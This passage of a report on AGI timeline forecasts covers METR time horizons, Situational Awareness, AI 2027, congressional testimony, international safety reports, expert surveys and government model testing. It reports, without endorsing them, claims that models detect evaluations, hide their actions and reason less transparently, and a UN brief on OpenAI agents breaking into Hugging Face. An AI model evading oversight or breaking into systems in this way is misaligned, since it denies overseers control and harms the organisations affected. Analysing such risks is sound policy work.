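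These replies support the estimated rate of progress better than the estimated level, and a date for AGI depends on both. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If AI's horizon in some necessary field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach the current software horizon. That would take almost four years at the slower rate and about a year and a half at the faster one.

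A model's time horizon also depends on whose working times it is measured against. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A five-hour horizon may therefore mean work that takes an experienced employee an hour or less. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, though he still believed the core results.

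## Essays and scenarios predicting AGI around 2027

Two former OpenAI researchers used trends like these to estimate when AGI could arrive. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027.

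### Counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner made his forecast in the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, effective compute rises a hundredfold if a developer trains with ten times as many operations and uses a new method that needs a tenth as many for the same result.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
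|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 factors of ten | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (total) | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Better use of models | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote worker |

Compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. The end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release, so at that rate their combined growth would be nearly five orders of magnitude, close to his best guess of five.

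Aschenbrenner called the last row "unhobbling" and didn't try to convert it into factors of ten. He wrote that a model in 2024 could usefully do the equivalent of about a few minutes of human thinking. If it could do months' worth, and use a computer as an employee does, it would be far more useful even if it were no smarter from one word to the next. This part of the forecast started well. Six months later, OpenAI announced o3, which reasons at length before answering.

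The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is from effective compute to ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, then inferred that a similar increase in effective compute would produce a similar jump to the level of PhDs and experts. But school ages aren't a scale with equal steps. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates, with "big error bars", that each tenfold increase improves a model's exam results by about one standard deviation of human scores. Five tenfold increases would take a model from the average test-taker to about the best in 3.5 million. That would be a huge gain on exams, but it might not let the model replace an expert at work. GPT-4 already beat most high school students on their exams, yet few employers could have hired it in place of one.

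Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is narrower than matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He thought AI would quickly learn to do the other tasks too, because millions of automated researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

Aschenbrenner had once doubted short timelines because singling out this decade seemed arbitrary. He changed his mind when he decided that we should be uncertain about how many more tenfold increases in effective compute AGI requires, and not directly about the year. Suppose someone thinks the answer is anywhere from 0 to 10, all equally likely. If five of those increases happen before 2028, they should put a 50 percent chance on AGI by then. The argument also implies that AGI could be a long way off if it doesn't come soon, because Aschenbrenner expected growth in effective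 compute to slow sharply in the early 2030s. By that point, companies could hardly spend more on computers and would already have found the easiest improvements in chips and algorithms.

### What Aschenbrenner's standing added

Most of the numbers were public, so anyone could redo the calculation. Aschenbrenner took training compute from Epoch AI, algorithmic efficiency from published research on image recognition and language models, and recent gains from the prices developers charged. The Council of Economic Advisers later gave a figure of fourfold annual growth in training compute, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which is slightly faster than his.

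His standing mattered more on the question of whether developers would run out of training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a large copy of the internet held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Aschenbrenner admitted that there was "a very real chance things stall out". He expected developers to find a way around the shortage, partly because a person can learn a lot from one textbook by working through the problems, and a model might learn to do something similar. He also relied on "insider bullishness", and quoted Dario Amodei's guess that data would not block progress. He relied partly on rumor for his claims about the largest planned computer clusters.

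Readers could reasonably suppose that someone who had worked at OpenAI until April knew more than he could publish, but they couldn't check whether he did. He also had money at stake. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast depended on assumptions that "demand further scrutiny". One of these concerned data, and if it had failed, growth in compute alone would not have been enough.

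### How AI speeds up AI research in *AI 2027*

Aschenbrenner extended straight trend lines to 2027, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues projected faster progress than those trends implied. Their scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its models to do AI research. They measure how much the models speed up this research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it.

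OpenBrain's multiplier for algorithmic progress reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The effect on overall progress is smaller, because AI 2027 attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growing compute. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by 25 percent, and a multiplier of 3 doubles it. The multiplier then climbs during 2027 as each model helps to build a better one, and AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 says this could happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

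The authors did not assume the acceleration would last forever. In one of their examples, AI makes research 100 times faster, and the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every 3.65 days instead of every year. But after perhaps five to ten halvings, researchers run out of improvements to find.

*AI 2027* makes its own forecast, but it begins by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. An official would therefore have been partly mistaken to treat it as independent confirmation of what those executives were telling governments.

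### The medians and the revisions

Many readers took *AI 2027* to predict that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than her median. Suppose she gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent each to 2028 and 2029, and 50 percent to all later years together, with no more than 10 percent on any one of them. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, because she thinks AGI is as likely to come after that as before.

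The detailed forecasts were for a "superhuman coder", which Eli Lifland described to the Lawfare podcast as an AI system as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. In the story this arrives before AGI. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives these medians, with 80 percent intervals in parentheses:

| Model | Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
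| Time horizons, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |

Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028 when they allowed for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The story's timeline was closer to Kokotajlo's view. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

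In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than the earlier models had predicted. One reason was that Kokotajlo's group now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before full automation.

In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress had run at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the events the story predicts by the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. By that measure the forecast was good, and much closer than the December revision had suggested.

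Some real events came later than in the scenario, and others came earlier. In the story, OpenBrain has a model that is good at hacking in late 2025, but Anthropic did not announce Claude Mythos Preview until April 2026. The story's Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, more than a year after the real Pentagon signed contracts with four developers.

The authors graded their own predictions, and only the easier ones could be checked by August 2026. They had written that their predictions up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that those for 2027 were much less certain because they depended on AI speeding up AI research. A good grade in August 2026 is therefore better evidence for the trends than for the predicted speedup in AI research. The update's new forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow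 for pauses like the one OpenAI announced a month later.

### Objections to the models

titotal, a pseudonymous critic, attacked the models behind the story. A great deal turned on how much easier or harder each doubling of AI's time horizon becomes. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the first takes six months, then infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months. Under that assumption it hardly matters how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do, because the model soon predicts that AI can do tasks of any length. There is something to be said for the assumption, since a person who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one. But two years of fast growth can't show whether AI works the same way.

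Critics also doubted that success on tidy benchmark tasks would carry over to real work. In the discussion of titotal's critique, one person replied that the forecast already covered messy, open-ended research engineering, and that a system unable to do it would not count as a superhuman coder. This answers the charge that the forecast's standard was too low, but doesn't show that the forecast allowed enough time for AI to meet it. The same person conceded that the adjustment for messy work might be too small.

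FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, was more skeptical than Kokotajlo's team. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains this skepticism by pointing to the work of deciding which approach to try first, dividing a project among a team of agents and putting the pieces back together. FutureSearch (2025) still put "significant probability" on superhuman coders arriving soon. To its credit, Kokotajlo's team published FutureSearch's later dates beside its own, but someone who read only the story would not have seen them.

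### What Vance read, and what he believed

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President Vance, who said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, automatic transcript). Douthat's previous guest was Kokotajlo (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*), so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

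Vance had evidently not adopted the timeline of the story he had just read, in which AI surpasses everyone at everything in less than three years. When Douthat suggested that he was predicting relatively slow change compared with such forecasts, Vance agreed. He pointed out that there were more bank tellers than before the cash machine, and thought AI might let truck drivers get more sleep and earn higher wages.

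Douthat also asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Three months earlier, in Paris, he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". *AI 2027* has one ending in which the United States slows down and another in which it races on, so it may have helped him take the question seriously. But Douthat brought up the pause, and an American vice president would think about competition with China even without the scenario.

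The interview also affects how much of Vance's alarm a year later can be attributed to Mythos. He told Douthat that the world could wake up "very soon" without cybersecurity, and that bank accounts could stop being safe. The White House briefing in April 2026 probably made the danger more urgent to him, but he had described it eleven months before. He doesn't suggest a date for AGI in his later comments either. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports his unease about AI that people treat as a person.

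Policy is a less reliable guide to what officials have read. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes Aschenbrenner's prediction that the American and Chinese governments would recognize the importance of superintelligence within a few years, and that Washington would nationalize the research. By late 2026 the White House had a Super Intelligence Force and was influencing which models companies could release, though it had not nationalized any of the companies. Officials could have adopted these policies because of Mythos and the break-ins, without having read the essays.

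### Why the story traveled further than the models

Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper but hadn't listened to the Kokotajlo interview, and Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist. A busy official can get the gist of a story in one reading, but an interval from 2026 to 2095 is hard to remember or repeat to a colleague.

Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the draft of AI 2027 to make it more engaging, and AI 2027 jokingly credits him with "the fun parts". Officials could also recognize their own roles in the plot, in which the Defense Department buys AI and a Chinese leader decides whether to steal it. Unlike a table of median forecasts, the story could show a vice president what he might have to decide.

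Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work through specific possibilities even when each is unlikely. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 35 percent. Yet readers tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail. The title "AI 2027" also gives one year and no range, so people who repeat it present the most likely year as if it were the whole forecast.

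In Schiff and Schiff's experiment with legislators, plain expert information attracted nearly as much attention as stories, which is a reason not to exaggerate the advantage of stories. *AI 2027* included both a story and forecasts, and some readers may have thought the story deserved their time because of the forecasts.

### Kokotajlo's testimony

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In his published remarks, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these companies were starting to train it to do the whole research process. He thought they could succeed "any year now", and his guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

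The 50 percent is therefore for automating AI research, including decisions about what to study, and not for AGI in the usual sense, though a system that did all of an AI researcher's work would meet Aschenbrenner's definition. Kokotajlo expects much more capable AI to follow, but a senator who repeated the figure as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 would be merging two forecasts, as Senator Blumenthal did in 2023. Because research includes coding, Kokotajlo must have thought AI was at least as likely to fully automate coding by the same date, which suggests that he had moved his forecast earlier since the December revision.

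He spent more of his five minutes on whether people would notice if AI systems pursued their own goals. He argued that noticing was getting harder because models are increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide their actions. A senator could find these problems alarming without accepting the 2028 date.

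Kokotajlo also suggested that the leading companies cut the share of their compute that goes to AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent. If total compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the companies would make up for this fivefold cut in about 14 months, which is perhaps a shorter delay than senators imagined.

The invitation shows that the subcommittee thought Kokotajlo was worth hearing, but not how many of its members had read *AI 2027* or whether any of them expected AGI sooner afterward.

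### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Eighteen days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". This is the mechanism behind the forecast in *AI 2027*. Amodei could see his own company's data, which Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner could not, but his claim is grade 4 for the same reason.

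According to the news agency ANI, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei.

Kokotajlo told the senators that the three men "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". As a test, he proposed checking whether progress toward automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed. The test is good in principle, but the companies hold most of the data. Without some such measure, it is difficult to know what the executives had agreed to. In a comment on the AI company employees' July letter, the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* had already called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many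 policies.

President Trump's September accord included external auditors, similar to Amodei's first request, but its reported terms did not limit the pace of development. Trump still opposed slowing down in December. He could have agreed with Amodei about the speed of progress but concluded, unlike him, that the United States had to move faster.

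## International scientific assessments

*AI 2027* rested on the judgment of a few forecasters, but officials could also read broader assessments that governments had requested. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the EU, the UN and the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report series. The UN created a separate panel in 2025. Neither the reports nor the panel has forecast a date for AGI. The dates come from surveys of experts and are decades apart.

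### Who has the last word

Britain had hosted the summit, so it commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and supplied a secretariat from UK AISI, according to the UK government (2025). Bengio had signed both of the 2023 warnings about AI. He appoints the writers and senior advisers. The UN, the EU, the OECD and the governments invited to Bletchley each nominate a member of an advisory panel that comments on drafts.

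The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) requires writers to make clear where experts agree, to explain where and why they disagree, and to make no policy recommendations. If the panel can't agree on a passage, the chair decides. Members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

In a press release, the UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for Bengio's report. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but a government that wanted Bengio's report to make AGI look nearer or further away could only object. This protects the text from governments but gives one scientist a lot of power over it.

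The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) records objections from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on human rights and AI's effects on society. None of his objections concerned the pace of progress, perhaps because the text already included every view of it.

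Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the interim report and the first full report. The 2026 edition doesn't list the United States among the nominating governments, and gives no reason. The US government apparently had no nominee, although it has the most power over frontier developers, most of which are American.

### From "experts disagree" to four scenarios

The interim report defines AGI in close to the usual way, as a system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". But its subject is "general-purpose AI", which has a much less demanding definition that ChatGPT already met. The next two editions are *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

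| Edition | Contributors | Pace of progress | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 75 experts | Some expect a slowdown, others think "extremely rapid progress is possible or likely" | Experts disagree about whether it needs major breakthroughs |
| January 2025 | 96 experts | "Anything from slow to extremely rapid" | "Substantial disagreement" about whether existing methods can achieve it |
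| February 2026 | More than 100 experts | Could stall, slow, continue or accelerate, with "little expert consensus" on which | Plausible by 2030 |

The interim report is most useful where it explains why researchers disagreed. Some thought that larger models had made real advances in understanding and reasoning. They expected much more compute, perhaps with moderate new ideas, to bring AI to a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others thought that deep learning lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to form abstractions from little data. If so, AGI would require breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict. Officials can learn from this what evidence to watch for, though not when AGI will arrive. If larger models keep failing at causal reasoning, for example, the skeptics are more likely to be right.

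In October 2025 Bengio began publishing short updates between editions. He wrote in the foreword to the first (Bengio, 2025) that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes within months and sometimes weeks. This was a firmer statement about speed than the range in the January report. The second update (Bengio, 2025), in November, covered risk management.

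For the February 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues borrowed the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical comparison.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft, which leveled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
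| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Only the last scenario amounts to AGI. A report backed by some 30 governments and international bodies had now called AGI by 2030 plausible, whereas the American committee had said in 2016 that it was "at least decades" away. But the report doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so "plausible" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance.

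The more specific forecasts also have problems, which remained after review by 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if current trends continued, by 2030 AI would be able to do software tasks that take engineers several days. They relied on the older doubling time of seven months, although METR had published a much faster recent rate five days before the report came out. They also wrote that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, but later that fivefold annual growth was feasible until about 2030 and would multiply compute by roughly 3,000. The second figure is about 25 times the first, equivalent to two more years of growth at that rate.

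### The note on o3

The first full International AI Safety Report was finished on December 5, 2024, and was due out in late January. On December 20, OpenAI announced its results for o3. Bengio left the agreed text unchanged and added a two-page note of his own at the front.

He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He also cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 did on real, open-ended work.

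The report kept the experts' joint finding of "slow to extremely rapid" and added a footnote referring readers to the note. Only the note favored one end of the range. Apart from ARC Prize's puzzle test, the note's evidence was grade 4. The report's clearest indication of the direction of progress therefore came from a company announcement and one man's interpretation of it, although 96 experts had worked on the report for a year.

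Bengio was probably right to add the note. Without it, governments would have received a new report on AI capabilities that left out the most important result of the previous two months. He also kept his own judgment separate from the group's. But an official who cites "the International AI Safety Report" for the claim that progress may be accelerating is citing Bengio alone, because the other 95 experts had not agreed to that claim.

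### How much of the evidence comes from developers

In the reference lists, an asterisk marks anything an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. In the interim report, 10 of the first 19 references have one. These mostly introduce the leading models, so the share in the whole list may well be lower. But the rule misses some company research. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, came almost entirely from Google researchers, but it has no asterisk because it appeared in conference proceedings.

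The evidence that developers are using more resources is more independent of the companies than the evidence about what the newest methods achieve. In the 2026 edition, the growth rates for compute and task length come from Epoch AI and METR, and neither source has an asterisk. Asterisks are common beside claims about scaling laws and the techniques that let models reason for longer. Some of the most striking scores also come from developers. To illustrate rapid progress, the January 2025 edition used MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which the best score rose from about 5 percent in 2021 to 94.8 percent for OpenAI's o1, a figure reported by OpenAI.

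Companies also review drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to contribute to the next edition. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time. The companies could suggest changes, but the writers and Bengio decided whether to make them.

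### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio's Senate testimony, the safety report and the UN panel give officials only partly independent evidence, because he was involved in all three.

The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ressa told reporters that the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Bengio's other series instead requires writers to describe disagreements. Requiring consensus excludes weak claims, but also any date for AGI, because experts don't agree on one.

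dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists among the UN panel's warnings that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. In February, Bengio's other team had expected agents to complete tasks of several days only by 2030, and only if trends continued. The panel gave no year, but its forecast was more confident. It also found that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI "remain embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, so governments had few ways to check such a claim themselves. The Indian Express reported that a fuller assessment would follow in 2027.

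On September 21 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together in a real system, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This finding is relevant to whether AI could be catastrophic, but it gives no date for AGI.

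The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty about that risk as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The same reasoning applies to AGI timelines. An official who hears that nobody knows when AGI will arrive has no more reason to assume it will arrive in 2060 than in 2030.

### What surveys of experts found

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, the date moved up to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so they are the closest thing to a before-and-after measure of AGI timelines, though they covered researchers' views, not officials'.

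The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also surveyed superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Survey | What would arrive | Date of a 50 percent chance |
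|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 (experts) | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 (superforecasters) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

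A single survey produced both dates, 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap shows how much answers depend on the wording, and how little most AI researchers have thought about these dates.

The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel's members would agree AGI exists before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80 percent. A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent, half of 80, so her own median would be later than 2050. But the survey's definition requires AI to beat top professionals in every office job, while AGI in the usual sense only has to match people, which AI would probably do sooner. The survey doesn't show which of these opposing corrections is larger.

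Experts have also been too cautious about some recent progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75 percent by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In September 2026 QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier. A model that can solve those problems can presumably solve the undergraduate-level ones too. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't establish how much earlier, because a benchmark covers far less than the work of every office job.

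### Ranges, dates and probabilities

Suppose half of all experts expect AGI in 2030 and the other half in 2060. The average is 2045, which none of them expects. The range of 2030 to 2060 is accurate, but a minister who would rather wait can cite the report and plan for 2060, while one who wants emergency powers can cite the same report and plan for 2030.

A probability is harder to misuse than the word "plausible". If being caught unprepared for AGI by 2030 would cost ten times as much as preparing for it, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of AGI by then is above 10 percent (assuming that preparation works). An official therefore needs to know whether the chance is 2 percent or 20 percent, and both "plausible" and a median of 2050 are compatible with either. AI Impacts also reported that its 2023 respondents gave machines a 10 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply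 than humans by 2027. Officials could have used that figure more easily than the 2047 date that people usually quote.

Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 percent chance that progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two, while superforecasters gave 8 percent. These estimates show the disagreement and still give planners probabilities they can use, but the interim report's account of the two camps does more to explain why the groups differ.

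*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, would have let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the UN panel's annual report, and change the report's wording if two-thirds of the council approved each amendment. Footnotes would show who disagreed, but the power to amend looks riskier because a large enough bloc could remove a forecast it disliked.

### How governments used the reports

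Members of the safety report's advisory panel are responsible for promoting its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) page presents the first full report and names the Australian contributors. The Office of the Chair announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that the second report's findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit that month. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that he hoped for serious conversations there but did not expect treaties. These sources show that the reports reached governments, but they are little evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

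The ministers' forewords are slightly better evidence of officials' beliefs. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, his French counterpart for AI, wrote of AI that experts continued "to disagree on its trajectory and the scope of its impact". The ministers, or whoever drafted the text for them, chose to mention this disagreement.

A year later, the reports were compatible with both sides of the British exchange about superintelligence. The government left the question open and could point to the uncertainty, while Lord Tarassenko cited the speed of progress when he asked for an expert commission.

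## Tests by government AI institutes

Britain and the United States already had institutes that tested frontier models when the UN panel called the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI "embryonic". UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and CAISI, its American counterpart, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Their results are grade 1 evidence about what models can do, but UK AISI warns readers not to treat its results as a forecast.

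### How the institutes get models

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The Trump administration renegotiated those agreements to fit its priorities and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

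NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described the terms of the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to help with hacking will do badly on a hacking test, however capable it is.

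UK AISI sends its tasks to models over an online connection, sometimes before the models are released. It often cannot train a model further, though further training might reveal abilities that ordinary instructions don't.

In September 2026 Sam Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra under its new framework for advanced models. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." The framework can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided to show the details only to participating companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, the Astra review was more like the 2024 tests than a drug approval, but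 outsiders can't confirm this.

Companies also had reasons to volunteer for tests. In June, after export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. When developers were deciding whether to accept tests two months later, the administration had already shown that it could restrict releases in other ways.

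### Who decides what the public sees

UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years, according to its post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. British officials may therefore have based some of their statements about AI in those years on tests that nobody outside could see. The institute's first overview, published in December 2025, doesn't name models or companies, so readers can't use it to check a particular developer's claims.

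By June 2026, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, though it was expected to keep testing models internally (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross to let CAISI resume publishing (his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

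It still had not resumed by November, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU.*, an Associated Press report in El Comercio. CAISI then had no permanent director, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might change or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection could bring CAISI more money.

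CAISI still publishes other work. In October, under a new name that includes "Super Intelligence", it helped Scale AI produce a chemistry benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The main gap in its publications is its own results for the newest American models.

### UK AISI's trends report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Each model usually attempted each task ten times, and the institute averaged the success rates.

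| Ability | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 23% (2022) | About 61% (2025) |
| Simplified steps toward self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

The institute gives the biology results relative to the score of a group of experts with PhDs, which was 38 percent. The models went from 40 percent below that score to 60 percent above it, and the table converts these results into percentage scores. The best model still got about four in ten questions wrong.

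In another experiment, which came closer to real use, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a difficult laboratory procedure. One group used AI, and a similar group had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34 percent of the AI group would have.

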